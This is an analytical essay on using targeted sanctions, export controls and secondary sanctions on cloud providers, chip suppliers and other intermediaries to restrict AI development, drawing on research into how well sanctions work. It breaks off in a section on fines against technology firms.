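# Targeted sanctions on cloud providers, deployers and other intermediaries as a way to restrict AI development

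## What the measures are and which firms they reach

A targeted sanction is a measure that a government or international body takes against named persons, firms or activities rather than against a whole country. Governments have long used such measures against terrorist financiers, arms traffickers and nuclear programs. By the mid-2020s the United States and, more narrowly, the European Union were also applying them, together with export controls, to the chips used to train AI models, the data centers that hold the chips, and access to the models.

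American officials have no jurisdiction over a company that trains models in Hangzhou, so they cannot order it to stop. But the company depends on firms that are subject to American law or have something to lose by ignoring it. An American company may have designed its best chips. It may rent more of these chips from a data center in Malaysia and sell its models through an American cloud platform. These firms are intermediaries, meaning that they stand between the developer and something it needs, such as chips, computing power, money or customers.

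A measure that covers one kind of intermediary can fail if it misses another. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes such a case, as the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China. US rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the top AI chips, but nothing seemed to stop providers from renting those companies the same chips by the hour in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers.

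In research on sanctions, the sender is the government or body that imposes a sanction, and the target is the party whose conduct or capacity the sender means to affect. In the large databases, both are usually countries. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews one that contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and sorts them into trade, financial, travel, arms and military sanctions. Complete trade bans affected 3 percent of all country pairs in the early 1990s and have affected less than a tenth of a percent since 2003. About 80 percent of the sanction regimes of 2023 did not restrict trade and used only the other types, which senders often aim at individuals or firms.

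Some targeted sanctions are narrower than others. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) ranks measures from most to least discriminating: asset freezes and travel bans on particular people and firms, then diplomatic sanctions, arms embargoes (which include goods useful for weapons programs), commodity bans, transport bans, and finally oil and financial-sector sanctions. An asset freeze on a single AI laboratory would be among the narrowest measures. A rule that denies top chips to every company with a Chinese parent is much broader, although it leaves most of China's trade untouched.

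### Asset freezes and export controls

Two American agencies run the lists that matter most here, and the lists do different things.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, mainly through the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN list). When OFAC lists a firm, US persons must block, or freeze, any of its property that they hold or that is in the United States. The firm still owns the property but cannot use, move or sell it. Property includes bank accounts, goods, contracts and intangible assets. US persons must also stop dealing with the firm, wherever it is, unless OFAC grants a license or an exemption applies. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. They must apply the same restrictions to any entity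 that is at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons, even if it is not on the list.

The ban covers dealings in general, including services, so an American cloud company could not rent a server to a listed AI developer, host its model or pay the developer for access to it.

Export controls restrict the supply of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires licenses to export certain items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may export, reexport from one foreign country to another, or transfer within a country specified items without a license. Depending on the entry, the requirement covers all items subject to the EAR or only some. For most listed firms, BIS presumes that it will refuse the license.

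BIS created the list in 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. Its regulations now allow it to list any firm that it reasonably believes poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy, even if the firm has not broken any export rule.

According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last revised November 2025), a US company may still deal with a listed entity, though BIS treats any such transaction as a red flag that calls for caution. A listing does not in itself stop a bank from wiring money to the firm or a customer from buying from it. An American business could therefore in principle pay a listed Chinese developer to use its model, provided that it sent no controlled software or technology in return and no other list prohibited the deal. The same purchase from a firm on the SDN list would be unlawful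 without authorization.

Rented computing power is a difficult case for controls on AI. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, BIS in 2023 regarded the supply of computing capacity as a service and treated the customer, rather than the cloud company, as the exporter. A cloud company from China could therefore fill a data center in Virginia with restricted chips, since nothing physical went to China, and sell the computing time back home. CSET found one possible legal basis for restricting this, which was BIS's power over what "US persons" do in support of certain users and uses, even where no item changes hands. It doubted that this power would be very effective, because foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams and providers had no duty to find out where their customers were. According to WilmerHale's *US Government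 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 is a significant exception to the earlier advice that computing capacity is a service outside the EAR.

### From chip designer to deployer

The supply chain for an AI model begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which contracts out manufacturing to a specialist such as TSMC in Taiwan. The designer supplies processors and the software needed to use them. It can withhold new chips as well as updates and technical support for old ones, though cutting off updates and support takes longer to do damage.

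Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in machines with memory, networking and cooling. They can refuse to deliver the machines or, after delivery, to provide spare parts and repairs. They also tend to know where the machines go.

The next intermediary is the data center operator. If it rents out computing power, it is a compute provider and can cut off access from one day to the next. But one data center can involve several companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the authorization scheme BIS set up for data centers in January 2025 had to allow for different companies owning the building, guarding it, owning the computing equipment, securing the network and using the computing power. A sender that wants to cut off a user has to work out which of these companies can do it.

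The developer, in the middle of the chain, buys or rents computing power, trains the model and then needs a way to get it to users. A host stores the model for download or runs it on its own servers, and can take it down. A reseller sells customers access to the model, often in a bundle with others. If it drops the developer, those customers have to get access another way. The deployer, last in the chain, builds the model into its own product, such as a customer service tool or programming assistant, or runs it for users without having developed it. It can withhold money and, in many cases, the usage data that help a developer improve its next model.

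Large companies often play several of these roles at once. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and hosts models developed by others. An order to such a company can take effect at four points in the chain, which is useful to the sender but puts more of the company's business at risk.

Refusals at different points also differ in how fast they work. Chips already bought keep running after the seller withdraws, so a sales ban limits growth but leaves the existing stock in place. A developer loses rented capacity when the provider closes the account. A developer that loses a host or deployer further down the chain loses income and reach but keeps its computing power, at least until money runs short.

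### Punishing, ordering and licensing the intermediary

A sender can threaten an intermediary in a third country with a secondary sanction, which is a penalty for dealing with the target. Kelley Drye's *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia* explains that OFAC may sanction a foreign bank for providing any service to a person blocked under the main US order on Russia, even if the transaction has no link to the United States. BIS made a similar threat concerning AI in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a foreign company might be added to the Entity List if it trains a model for a firm headquartered in China and the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

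Governments can also act more directly by ordering the intermediary to refuse service. On June 12, 2024, OFAC barred US persons from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, and with support and cloud-based services for business management, design and manufacturing software. OFAC counts software used over the internet as a cloud-based service, so the ban applies even when nothing is shipped. The European Union went further by restricting AI services specifically. From November 25, 2025, EU persons may not provide certain AI services or high-performance computing services to Russia (Ashurst, 2025). REVERA's *The EU Council Adopts the 19th Package of Sanctions* lists the AI services covered as access to models, and platforms for training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower task) and inference (running the model to get answers). It adds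 that the restrictions apply particularly to the Russian state sector.

The sender can instead supply the intermediary on conditions. The data center scheme of January 2025 offered approved operators chips without a separate license for each site, but those with the widest authorization had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule behind the scheme, and has since moved to rescind it, but it still attaches conditions to supply. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects a chip seller to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

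The choice depends largely on how much leverage the sender has over the intermediary. An order binds only those subject to the sender's law. A Malaysian data center company with no American owners or staff can ignore a US order, but it will take seriously the threat of a listing that would end its supply of American chips, and it may agree to check its customers in order to get those chips. If it buys its chips and keeps its money elsewhere, neither approach gives the sender much leverage.

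### What the sender wants to achieve

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, which adapted a scheme by the political scientist Francesco Giumelli, distinguishes three purposes of sanctions. A sanction can coerce the target into changing its behavior. It can constrain the target by denying it resources or making them more expensive, whatever the target decides to do. And it can signal to the target or to others that the target has violated a norm.

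One measure may serve several of these purposes. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, give the example of an asset freeze that aims to make someone stop financing terrorism and also leaves the terrorist group with less money to commit it. They also reject the charge that signals are empty. A sender that cuts off trade imposes costs on its own firms, and its willingness to accept those costs makes its condemnation more credible.

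Suppose a sender wants a developer to stop training ever larger models. To coerce the developer, the sender must make continued training more painful than stopping. It must also credibly promise to remove the developer from the list if it stops, since a firm that expects to stay listed regardless has no reason to comply. BIS lets listed firms petition for removal, but they stay under the restrictions while the petition is pending. The sender can constrain the developer without the developer's cooperation, as long as its suppliers cooperate. Even a listing that does not hurt the developer might work as a signal to other laboratories.

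*Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird 2023), a study of sanctions on organized crime, adds a goal that fits intermediaries unusually well, which it calls "shaping". This means changing the cost-benefit assessments of people whom the sender has not listed. For example, a cloud company might drop its riskiest customers after reading that a competitor has been listed. The sender's purpose affects whether sanctions count as a success, and research on United Nations sanctions has found that they constrain and signal more often than they coerce.

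### Why computing power, and how much time a shortage costs

Of the things a developer needs, computing power is the easiest to constrain. Data and research ideas can cross a border in an email. Advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and a government can count them. Training also consumes computing power in a way that permits a rough calculation:

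training time = total operations / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Total operations are the number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that the training run requires. Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak. Utilization is the share of that peak speed the developer gets in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

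In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak of 0.989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilization. Together the chips deliver about 3.96 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days.

Now suppose that a compute provider closes the account through which the developer rents half of its chips. With the remaining 5,000, the same run takes 293 days. With 1,000, it takes four years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Under this formula, a shortage of chips delays the run but never makes it impossible. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast other developers are progressing.

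A developer limited to slower chips can compensate by using more of them. By the same formula, 40,000 chips with a quarter of the H100's speed would in theory finish the run in the same 146 days. CSET warned in 2023 that Chinese companies might match the total performance of restricted chips by buying or renting enough unrestricted ones. In practice, more chips require more communication between them, which tends to lower utilization. At 30 percent utilization instead of 40, the original run would take 195 days. The developer can also look for a training method that needs fewer operations, which suppliers cannot withhold.

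The calculation covers a single training run. A developer also needs computing power for the experiments that come before it, most of which fail, and for answering users' requests afterward. A firm that loses half of its chips can keep its main training run on schedule for a while by using fewer chips for experiments and user requests, so a cutoff may first slow research or worsen service.

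## What research on targeted sanctions has found

Governments turned to targeted sanctions largely because of the harm a comprehensive trade embargo did in Iraq. The UN Security Council imposed the embargo after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner 2011) cites estimates that Iraq's GDP fell by about half, that the country lost $175 billion to $250 billion in possible oil revenue, and that the price of a family's monthly food supply rose 250-fold over five years. In 1999, while the embargo was still in force, Richard Garfield estimated that there had been between 100,000 and 227,000 excess deaths among young children from August 1991 to March 1998.

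Most policymakers had expected the embargo on Iraq to lead to a quick coup against Saddam Hussein. Instead, he stayed in power, obstructed the UN's weapons inspectors and shifted much of the blame for Iraqis' suffering onto the UN. Hardly any sanctions had ever cost a target so much, so their apparent failure cast doubt on sanctions in general. But Drezner considers the embargo quite effective at keeping Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction.

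Several European governments then funded a search for better alternatives to comprehensive embargoes. Switzerland held meetings on financial sanctions at Interlaken in 1998 and 1999, Germany followed with conferences on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden worked on how the UN could administer its sanctions. Researchers at Brown University wrote a manual with a model Security Council resolution. When Drezner wrote his review, the UN had not imposed a comprehensive embargo for 15 years.

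### Pressure on the people responsible

The older theory of sanctions assumed that if a population suffers enough, it will press its leaders to change course. Tostensen and Bull (2002), in *Are Smart Sanctions Feasible?*, call this the "pain-gain" formula. It can hold where an opposition is strong, as they accept it did in South Africa. In a dictatorship, the people who suffer usually have no way to put pressure on the ruler. An embargo can even strengthen the ruler, because it makes goods scarce and the government can let its supporters profit from the scarcity.

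The reformers called their alternative "smart sanctions", by analogy with smart bombs. The sender freezes the bank accounts and bans the travel of the people who make the policy, or of those whose support the ruler needs, while food and medicine stay exempt. The people targeted lose money and status, and they are in a position to change the policy or press the ruler to change it. In theory, smart sanctions should therefore harm fewer bystanders and change policy more often, though they could do the first without the second.

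Tostensen and Bull doubted both. The new theory still depends on someone inside the country turning private losses into a change of policy, and senders seldom know a closed regime well enough to identify that person. Most of their objections were practical. A sender has to name its targets, but when the Security Council aimed its 1999 flight ban on Afghanistan at aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated, nobody had photographed most of the people who might count as Taliban. Targets can put property in relatives' names or use banks that keep their customers secret, and Security Council debates give them time to do so before the freeze begins. Enforcement takes people who understand international banking, whom the UN was unlikely to recruit and keep, so a narrower sanction is not necessarily cheaper to enforce. The Council's members also have their own interests. In July 2001 Russia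 blocked an American and British proposal to make the Iraq sanctions more targeted.

When Tostensen and Bull wrote, the UN Security Council had never ordered all member states to freeze the personal assets of a government's members, so their doubts about such freezes were a forecast based on experience with cruder measures. Some of the problems they foresaw are specific to the UN, and they note that the United States can act without a public debate when it acts alone. Hidden ownership, however, is a problem for anyone who imposes sanctions.

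### Financial sanctions compared with trade sanctions

Shagabutdinova and Berejikian (2007), in *Deploying Sanctions while Protecting Human Rights*, knew of no earlier statistical test of the second prediction across many cases. They started with the 115 cases in the standard dataset of the time and removed strategic embargoes, economic warfare during armed conflicts and cases with several senders, which left 92. They then compared cases with only trade sanctions, only financial sanctions, and both.

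They measured success on two scales. One runs from 0, for no concession, to 4, for a full concession to a major demand. The other asks how far the sender got the policy result it wanted, from 1 for failure to 4 for success. Their regression held other influences constant, among them the cost to the target, the relative size of the two economies and the use of military force. It gave these predicted chances for an otherwise average case:

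| | Trade only | Financial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result, concessions | 6.0% | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| Worst result, concessions | 44.2% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Best result, policy | 11.3% | 34.5% | 31.2% |
| Worst result, policy | 41.3% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

These are large differences, and Shagabutdinova and Berejikian concluded that senders need not choose between a humane policy and an effective one.

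But the financial sanctions in this dataset have little in common with a freeze on a company's assets. As Drezner points out, the cases date from before 1990 and mostly involve a donor cutting off aid to a government. Donors give aid mainly to their allies, but the regression did not control for alliances. An ally may give in because it values the relationship, in which case it might have given in to a trade sanction too.

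The evidence that financial sanctions are more humane is weaker than later citations suggest. Shagabutdinova and Berejikian had no usable data on harm to civilians, so they used the length of a dispute as a stand-in. Drezner cites them as having found that financial sanctions were shorter, but their estimate for purely financial sanctions points toward longer disputes and is not statistically significant. A 2009 study by Dursun Peksen supports Drezner better, finding that respect for people's physical safety declined more under comprehensive sanctions than under targeted ones.

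### The United Nations record

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, studied sanctions that were targeted from the start. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, its database covers all UN targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014. These comprise 23 country regimes, which the group divided into 63 episodes to track changes in the type and purpose of the sanctions. Researchers coded hundreds of variables for each episode. The first variable in the group's codebook (2019) is the number of months between when the Security Council first took note of a conflict and when it imposed sanctions, which bears on Tostensen and Bull's worry about early warning. *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, compares the episodes.

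The consortium judged separately how well sanctions coerced, constrained and signaled. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions meant to constrain or to signal were effective 27 percent of the time, and those meant to coerce only 10 percent of the time.

Ten percent of 63 episodes is only about six, and some episodes may not have been attempts at coercion, so judging two or three of them differently would noticeably change the rate. Research on arms embargoes makes the gap between constraining and coercing more believable. Work by Michael Brzoska, cited by Drezner, found that embargoes became better over time at stopping weapons from reaching fighters but changed the target's behavior in less than 8 percent of cases. Still, a 27 percent rate means that the UN failed to constrain its targets in almost three out of four attempts, even though every member state had a duty to apply the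 sanctions.

### Clear goals and who decides what counts as success

In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, Djankov and Su (2024) ask whether sanctions work better when the sender can measure its goal. They answer yes in the abstract, writing that sanctions to prevent or end wars and to stop terrorism have a significant deterrent effect, while sanctions over human rights or democracy tend to fail.

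Djankov and Su's own tables do not support the claim about measurable goals. They studied sanctions from 1993 to 2022 and matched each goal with an index, such as conflict deaths for sanctions meant to end a war. They scaled every index so that a higher number is better. The estimates for ending wars (−0.052) and preventing them (−0.038) are statistically significant and in the wrong direction. The estimate for terrorism is also negative, and it is significant when only American sanctions are counted. In the body of the paper, Djankov and Su write that sanctions "do not associate with positive outcomes". Their results do not prove that sanctions make wars worse, since senders impose such sanctions on countries where a war is going on.

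Felbermayr and colleagues used a later release of the same sanctions database and reported much better outcomes. Of 455 cases in which the sender wanted to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success and about 15 percent in failure, and most of the rest were still in place. Djankov and Su found that civil liberties were worse in countries under such sanctions. The findings probably differ because the database takes its outcomes from public documents and announcements by the sender, while Djankov and Su used outside measures of conditions in the country. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves warn that a government may have changed its aims by the time it declares an end to sanctions.

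The review also reports that economists often call a sanction effective if it does economic damage, while political scientists ask whether the target changed its policy. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Djankov and Su cite one study that found UN sanctions reduced a target's GDP by a quarter over ten years, and another that found a 0.39 percent loss of income per person and no lasting effect.

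Sources conflict on whether targeted sanctions work better than broad ones, and it would be unwise to rely much on either claim. Felbermayr and colleagues write that smart sanctions are usually more successful, citing David Cortright and George Lopez (2002). Drezner quotes the same two scholars, also from 2002, as saying that comprehensive sanctions obviously work better. Felbermayr and colleagues also write that complete trade sanctions are more effective than partial ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for narrow measures. The database they use does not define smart sanctions.

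### Drezner's case against smart sanctions, and a reply

Drezner argued in 2011 that smart sanctions had spread because they solved problems for the senders. The United States and Britain could keep using sanctions. Russia, China and France could go along without losing valuable trade. Human rights groups, which had attacked the Iraq embargo, had much less to object to. A sender could show that it was doing something, and it lost so little that it could keep the sanctions in place indefinitely. These benefits did not depend on the target giving in, and Drezner found no systematic evidence that targets gave in more often than under comprehensive sanctions.

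Libya was the best example of targeted sanctions working, since it renounced terrorism and later its weapons programs, but the sanctions there were combined with secret negotiations and, after the invasion of Iraq, an unspoken threat of war. Financial sanctions hurt the economies of Iran and North Korea without bringing concessions. A study of American attempts to use access to capital markets against Sudan, Russia and China found that the targeted entities raised money elsewhere at minimal cost.

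Drezner also offers a reason to expect this. Smart sanctions can work only by causing discontent among powerful people, so they fail if the government compensates those people. A broad embargo might also work through mass unrest or the fall of the regime. This is an argument about what could happen, and Iraq shows that an embargo can also fail to work in any of these ways.

He returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* ten years later, and Justyna Gudzowska and John Prendergast of the Sentry, an investigative organization, replied. In the exchange, *Can Sanctions Be Smart?* (2022), they object that critics concentrate on measures against whole countries, while newer programs against corruption, terrorism or weapons proliferation target particular people and firms wherever they are. They also object to judging sanctions by whether they persuade the target to change course. They argue that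 nobody expected sanctions to make Osama bin Laden give up terrorism, and that the purpose was to add "friction" by making everything he wanted to do slower and more expensive. Sanctions on the Islamic State, for example, forced it to move money by courier.

Gudzowska and Prendergast focus mainly on the people who serve the main target, such as bankers, shippers and those who set up shell companies. These facilitators tend to be pragmatic and often have legitimate business to lose, so a threat of sanctions can influence them even if the main target is indifferent to it. Their leading example is Dan Gertler, a mining billionaire close to Joseph Kabila, then president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The United States sanctioned Gertler, one of his partners and 19 companies in 2017, and 14 more companies in 2018. Kabila did not run for a third term. Gudzowska and Prendergast conclude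 from conversations in the region that the sanctions played a substantial part in this, but Kabila was also under other forms of pressure at the time. There is better evidence that Gertler lobbied hard to get off the sanctions list, which suggests that being on it hurt him.

Drezner conceded the Congo case but called friction without a change in behavior "sanctioning for sanctioning's sake". This seems too strict, because it gives a sender no credit for constraining a target. His other objections are stronger. He argued that targeted sanctions tend to broaden over time, because a sender that wants to reach a whole network has to keep adding to the list, and in some economies the network accounts for much of all business. Coercion also requires a credible promise to lift sanctions, and he doubted that the United States could still make one.

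### Threats that never become sanctions

The low success rates for coercion are all flawed because they count only sanctions that were imposed, and senders usually threaten first. A government that would give in under sanctions does better to give in at the threat, before it has lost anything. The sender then imposes nothing, and the case never enters the data. The remaining cases involve governments that would hold out anyway and some that were bluffing about holding out. The sender has to impose sanctions on these governments at least some of the time, or its next threat will not be credible.

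Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments and 40 of them give in. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in later. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 percent, although the sender got its way in 55 cases out of 100.

Researchers have usually found that between a quarter and a third of imposed sanctions succeed, though Robert Pape, who rechecked one of the main datasets in 1997, counted only about 5 percent as successes. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, who cite a 2009 study by Morgan, Bapat and Krustev, a newer dataset that includes threats shows targets changing their policies in over half of cases. Drezner reports from the same study that targets made partial or total concessions in 30 percent of cases and reached a negotiated settlement in another 25 percent. If "over half" is the sum of these two figures, nearly half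 of the successes were settlements, in which the sender may also have conceded something.

Even this count leaves out governments that avoided provoking a threat because they expected sanctions. Nobody can observe this deterrence directly, so the true rate is unknown. The correction also doesn't show whether targeted sanctions work better than broad ones, because threats of either kind can succeed.

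Threatening sanctions can be counterproductive when a government wants to limit what the target can do. Djankov and Su cite research by Sylvanus Afesorgbor, which found that trade between the sanctioning country and its target rose while sanctions were only a threat, because firms stocked up. An AI developer that hears of a coming ban on chip sales can do the same. A government therefore has reason to announce its threat early and clearly if it wants a developer to change its conduct, but to keep quiet until the rule takes effect if it wants to limit the developer's computing power.

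### What carries over to AI

Governments that act against AI developers mostly want to limit what the developers can build, so the 27 percent for constraining is a more relevant starting point than the 10 percent for coercion. It is still a rough one, because the UN mostly tried to keep weapons and money from governments and armed groups in conflicts. Far fewer companies make chips than sell rifles, which should improve a sender's chances. But unlike UN sanctions, American rules do not bind every country, and an AI developer may have a rich government behind it. Felbermayr and colleagues mention work by Ahn and Ludema on governments that shield important firms from sanctions.

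The percentage also doesn't measure how long a constraint lasts. A chip shortage only delays a training run, so the length of the delay is what matters.

Arms embargoes are probably the closest precedent, since they also withhold a particular kind of equipment. Tostensen and Bull argue that they usually come too late, when the area is already full of weapons. Late embargoes favor the side that already has the most weapons. A ban on chip sales should likewise hurt new laboratories more than an established developer whose data centers are already full of chips.

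The theory of elite pressure, in which targeted sanctions lead influential people to lobby a ruler, fits a company badly because the managers of an AI developer can stop a training run themselves. That should make coercion easier, unless their government wants the run to go ahead. But a company that only builds advanced models may lose as much by stopping as by staying under sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues report that threats work better when the demand is precise, which seems useful here because "no training run above 10²⁶ operations" is more precise than a demand to stop endangering national security.

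The argument about facilitators is the part of this research that best fits compute providers and other intermediaries. A cloud company earns most of its money from customers whom no government objects to, and it has no stake in any one developer's plans. In banking, Drezner writes, a warning from the US Treasury was enough to make foreign banks drop terrorist entities, because they needed access to American banks. Support for the argument comes mainly from individual cases like this one and Gertler's, not from a measured success rate. Such a rate would be hard to calculate, because the selection problem applies to intermediaries too. No sanctions database records the developers that a provider quietly drops out of caution, or the lawful customers it turns away for the same reason (over-compliance).

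## How liability makes intermediaries enforce a sanction

Banks leave better records of such refusals than cloud companies do. A bank in Istanbul sending dollars abroad for a customer usually goes through a correspondent bank. Correspondent banks carry out cross-border payments for banks that have no branch in the other country, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Dollar payments normally pass through an American correspondent. That gives US authorities jurisdiction even over a payment between two foreigners, and it exposes the correspondent to strict liability, meaning that the government can punish it for a prohibited payment it did not know about.

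Secondary sanctions also threaten the foreign bank itself. On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut off foreign banks for significant transactions with Russia's military industry. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that this applied whether or not the bank had acted knowingly.

Such threats have worked even when the intermediary's own government opposed compliance. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, EU law forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions and gave them a right to compensation. They left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the dollar (Hilgenstock 2025, *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*).

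Sanctions on tankers carrying Russian oil come close to a controlled test of liability for intermediaries. By late October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers, Britain 519 and the United States 215, with only 152 on all three lists. Hilgenstock reports that the American listings had a stronger effect than the other two. A foreign port or refinery that deals with an American-listed tanker risks punishment by the US Treasury, but EU and British listings carry no such risk.

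### What the order of December 2023 achieved

Turkish exports to Russia fell quickly in response, dropping by 28.3 percent to $4.16 billion in the first half of 2024, according to Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Turkey's combined exports of goods with military uses to Russia and its neighbors fell by 40 percent in the first quarter. Exporters had therefore not simply moved the trade to neighbors such as Kazakhstan.

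The effect in China was sharp but brief. Chinese exports to Russia were nearly 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, the first fall since the war began, according to The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin’s Boasts, U.S. Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024). But over the first half of the year, Russia's imports from China fell by little more than 1 percent, according to the newspaper's *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024).

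BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that large Chinese banks, including ICBC, stopped accepting payments from Russian firms even in yuan. Small banks with no other international business took on some of those firms as customers. They may have been willing to do so because a bank with no dollar business doesn't lose much if the Treasury bans it from dollars.

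Russia's total imports were about 8 percent lower in the first eight months of 2024 than a year earlier, according to OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024). Re:Russia (2024) attributes the decline mainly to payment problems. These comparisons with the previous year have no control group. Turkish exports to Russia had also risen a great deal after the invasion, so part of their fall in 2024 may have been a return to normal.

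The results look weaker over a longer period. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* (2026) finds that Turkish exports of sensitive goods declined in 2023 and 2024 while India's grew, and that the timing of these changes only loosely matched specific US sanctions. It concludes that each round of sanctions moved the trade elsewhere instead of stopping it, though Russia paid more and got worse technology.

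Hilgenstock agrees that the goods kept flowing, but considers the order highly effective because it probably drove up their price. He adds that the threat was enough and that the United States took no enforcement action for almost two years. The claim about enforcement is slightly overstated, since the Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank, a small bank in Kyrgyzstan, in January 2025 for helping a blocked Russian bank evade sanctions. Still, the order changed the behavior of banks in several countries with little enforcement.

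### Whether cloud computing has a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this kind of power comes from. Many economic networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state can exploit a hub if it has jurisdiction over the hub and the domestic institutions to give it orders. The state can then watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

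Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15 percent, though the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. In the wider cloud market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received over 60 percent of spending in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

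But concentration does not make these companies a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. A training run in Osaka does not have to pass through Amazon the way a dollar payment from Istanbul to Shanghai has to pass through the American banking system. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. If the three big American clouds all refuse a developer, it can still look for another provider that does not need their permission.

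The nearest equivalent to dollar clearing is the supply of advanced chips. The Japanese provider needs chips that an American company designed, and BIS can withhold them. This threat is weaker than the threat of cutting a bank off from dollar clearing, because a bank needs clearing every day, while a data center can keep using the chips it already has.

Using a hub to cut off foreign developers also conflicts with using it to monitor them. Tan points out that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from US cloud companies. Chinese developers who rent from those companies may therefore reveal something about their progress, and the United States would lose this information if it cut them off. Nobody outside the agencies can say how useful this information is.

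### When refusing is the cheaper choice

A provider that cannot tell its prohibited customers from its lawful ones has to decide about the whole class. If it cares only about expected profit, it refuses the class when

share of customers who are prohibited × chance of detection × penalty > profit per customer

Suppose a provider earns $2 million from each customer in some class. Five percent of them are secretly buying for a sanctioned developer, the government detects 30 percent of such cases, and the penalty is $200 million. The expected loss per customer is 0.05 × 0.30 × $200 million, or $3 million. That is more than the provider earns from each customer, so it turns all of them away, although 95 percent are lawful.

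The provider would keep serving this class of customers if it thought that fewer than about 3.3 percent of them were prohibited. Checking who its customers are might lower the share enough. If checks lowered it to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $600,000, and the provider could spend more than $1 million per customer on checks and still make a profit. For a customer worth $5,000 a year, no serious check is worth the money. Small customers in risky countries are therefore likely to lose service first, even if they are not prohibited.

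The penalty varies between intermediaries because it includes the business each would lose. If a smaller provider would lose only $20 million, its expected loss is $300,000, and it takes the customers that the larger one refused. The small Chinese banks did this. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in shipping records from neutral countries. Firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more with the sanctions on Russia, while domestic firms in general increased their exports of sanctioned goods.

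The formula does not account for a provider's fear of a penalty that would put it out of business. In the example, each customer has a 1.5 percent chance of triggering the penalty. If these chances are independent, a provider with 100 such customers has a 78 percent chance of at least one detected case. If a single case would end its supply of chips, the provider might refuse all such customers even if each one were much more profitable.

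Under strict liability, an honest provider is as exposed as a careless one unless the authorities choose to be lenient. A knowledge standard, such as the one in BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, makes it safer to serve customers the provider has no reason to suspect, but it can also make it safer not to ask customers questions.

### Fines on technology firms

American authorities have fined cloud companies far less than $200 million. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to OFAC and BIS. In its enforcement notice, OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which Microsoft supplied about $12 million worth of software and services to blocked persons and to users in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. Many of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft did not always know who the final customer was.

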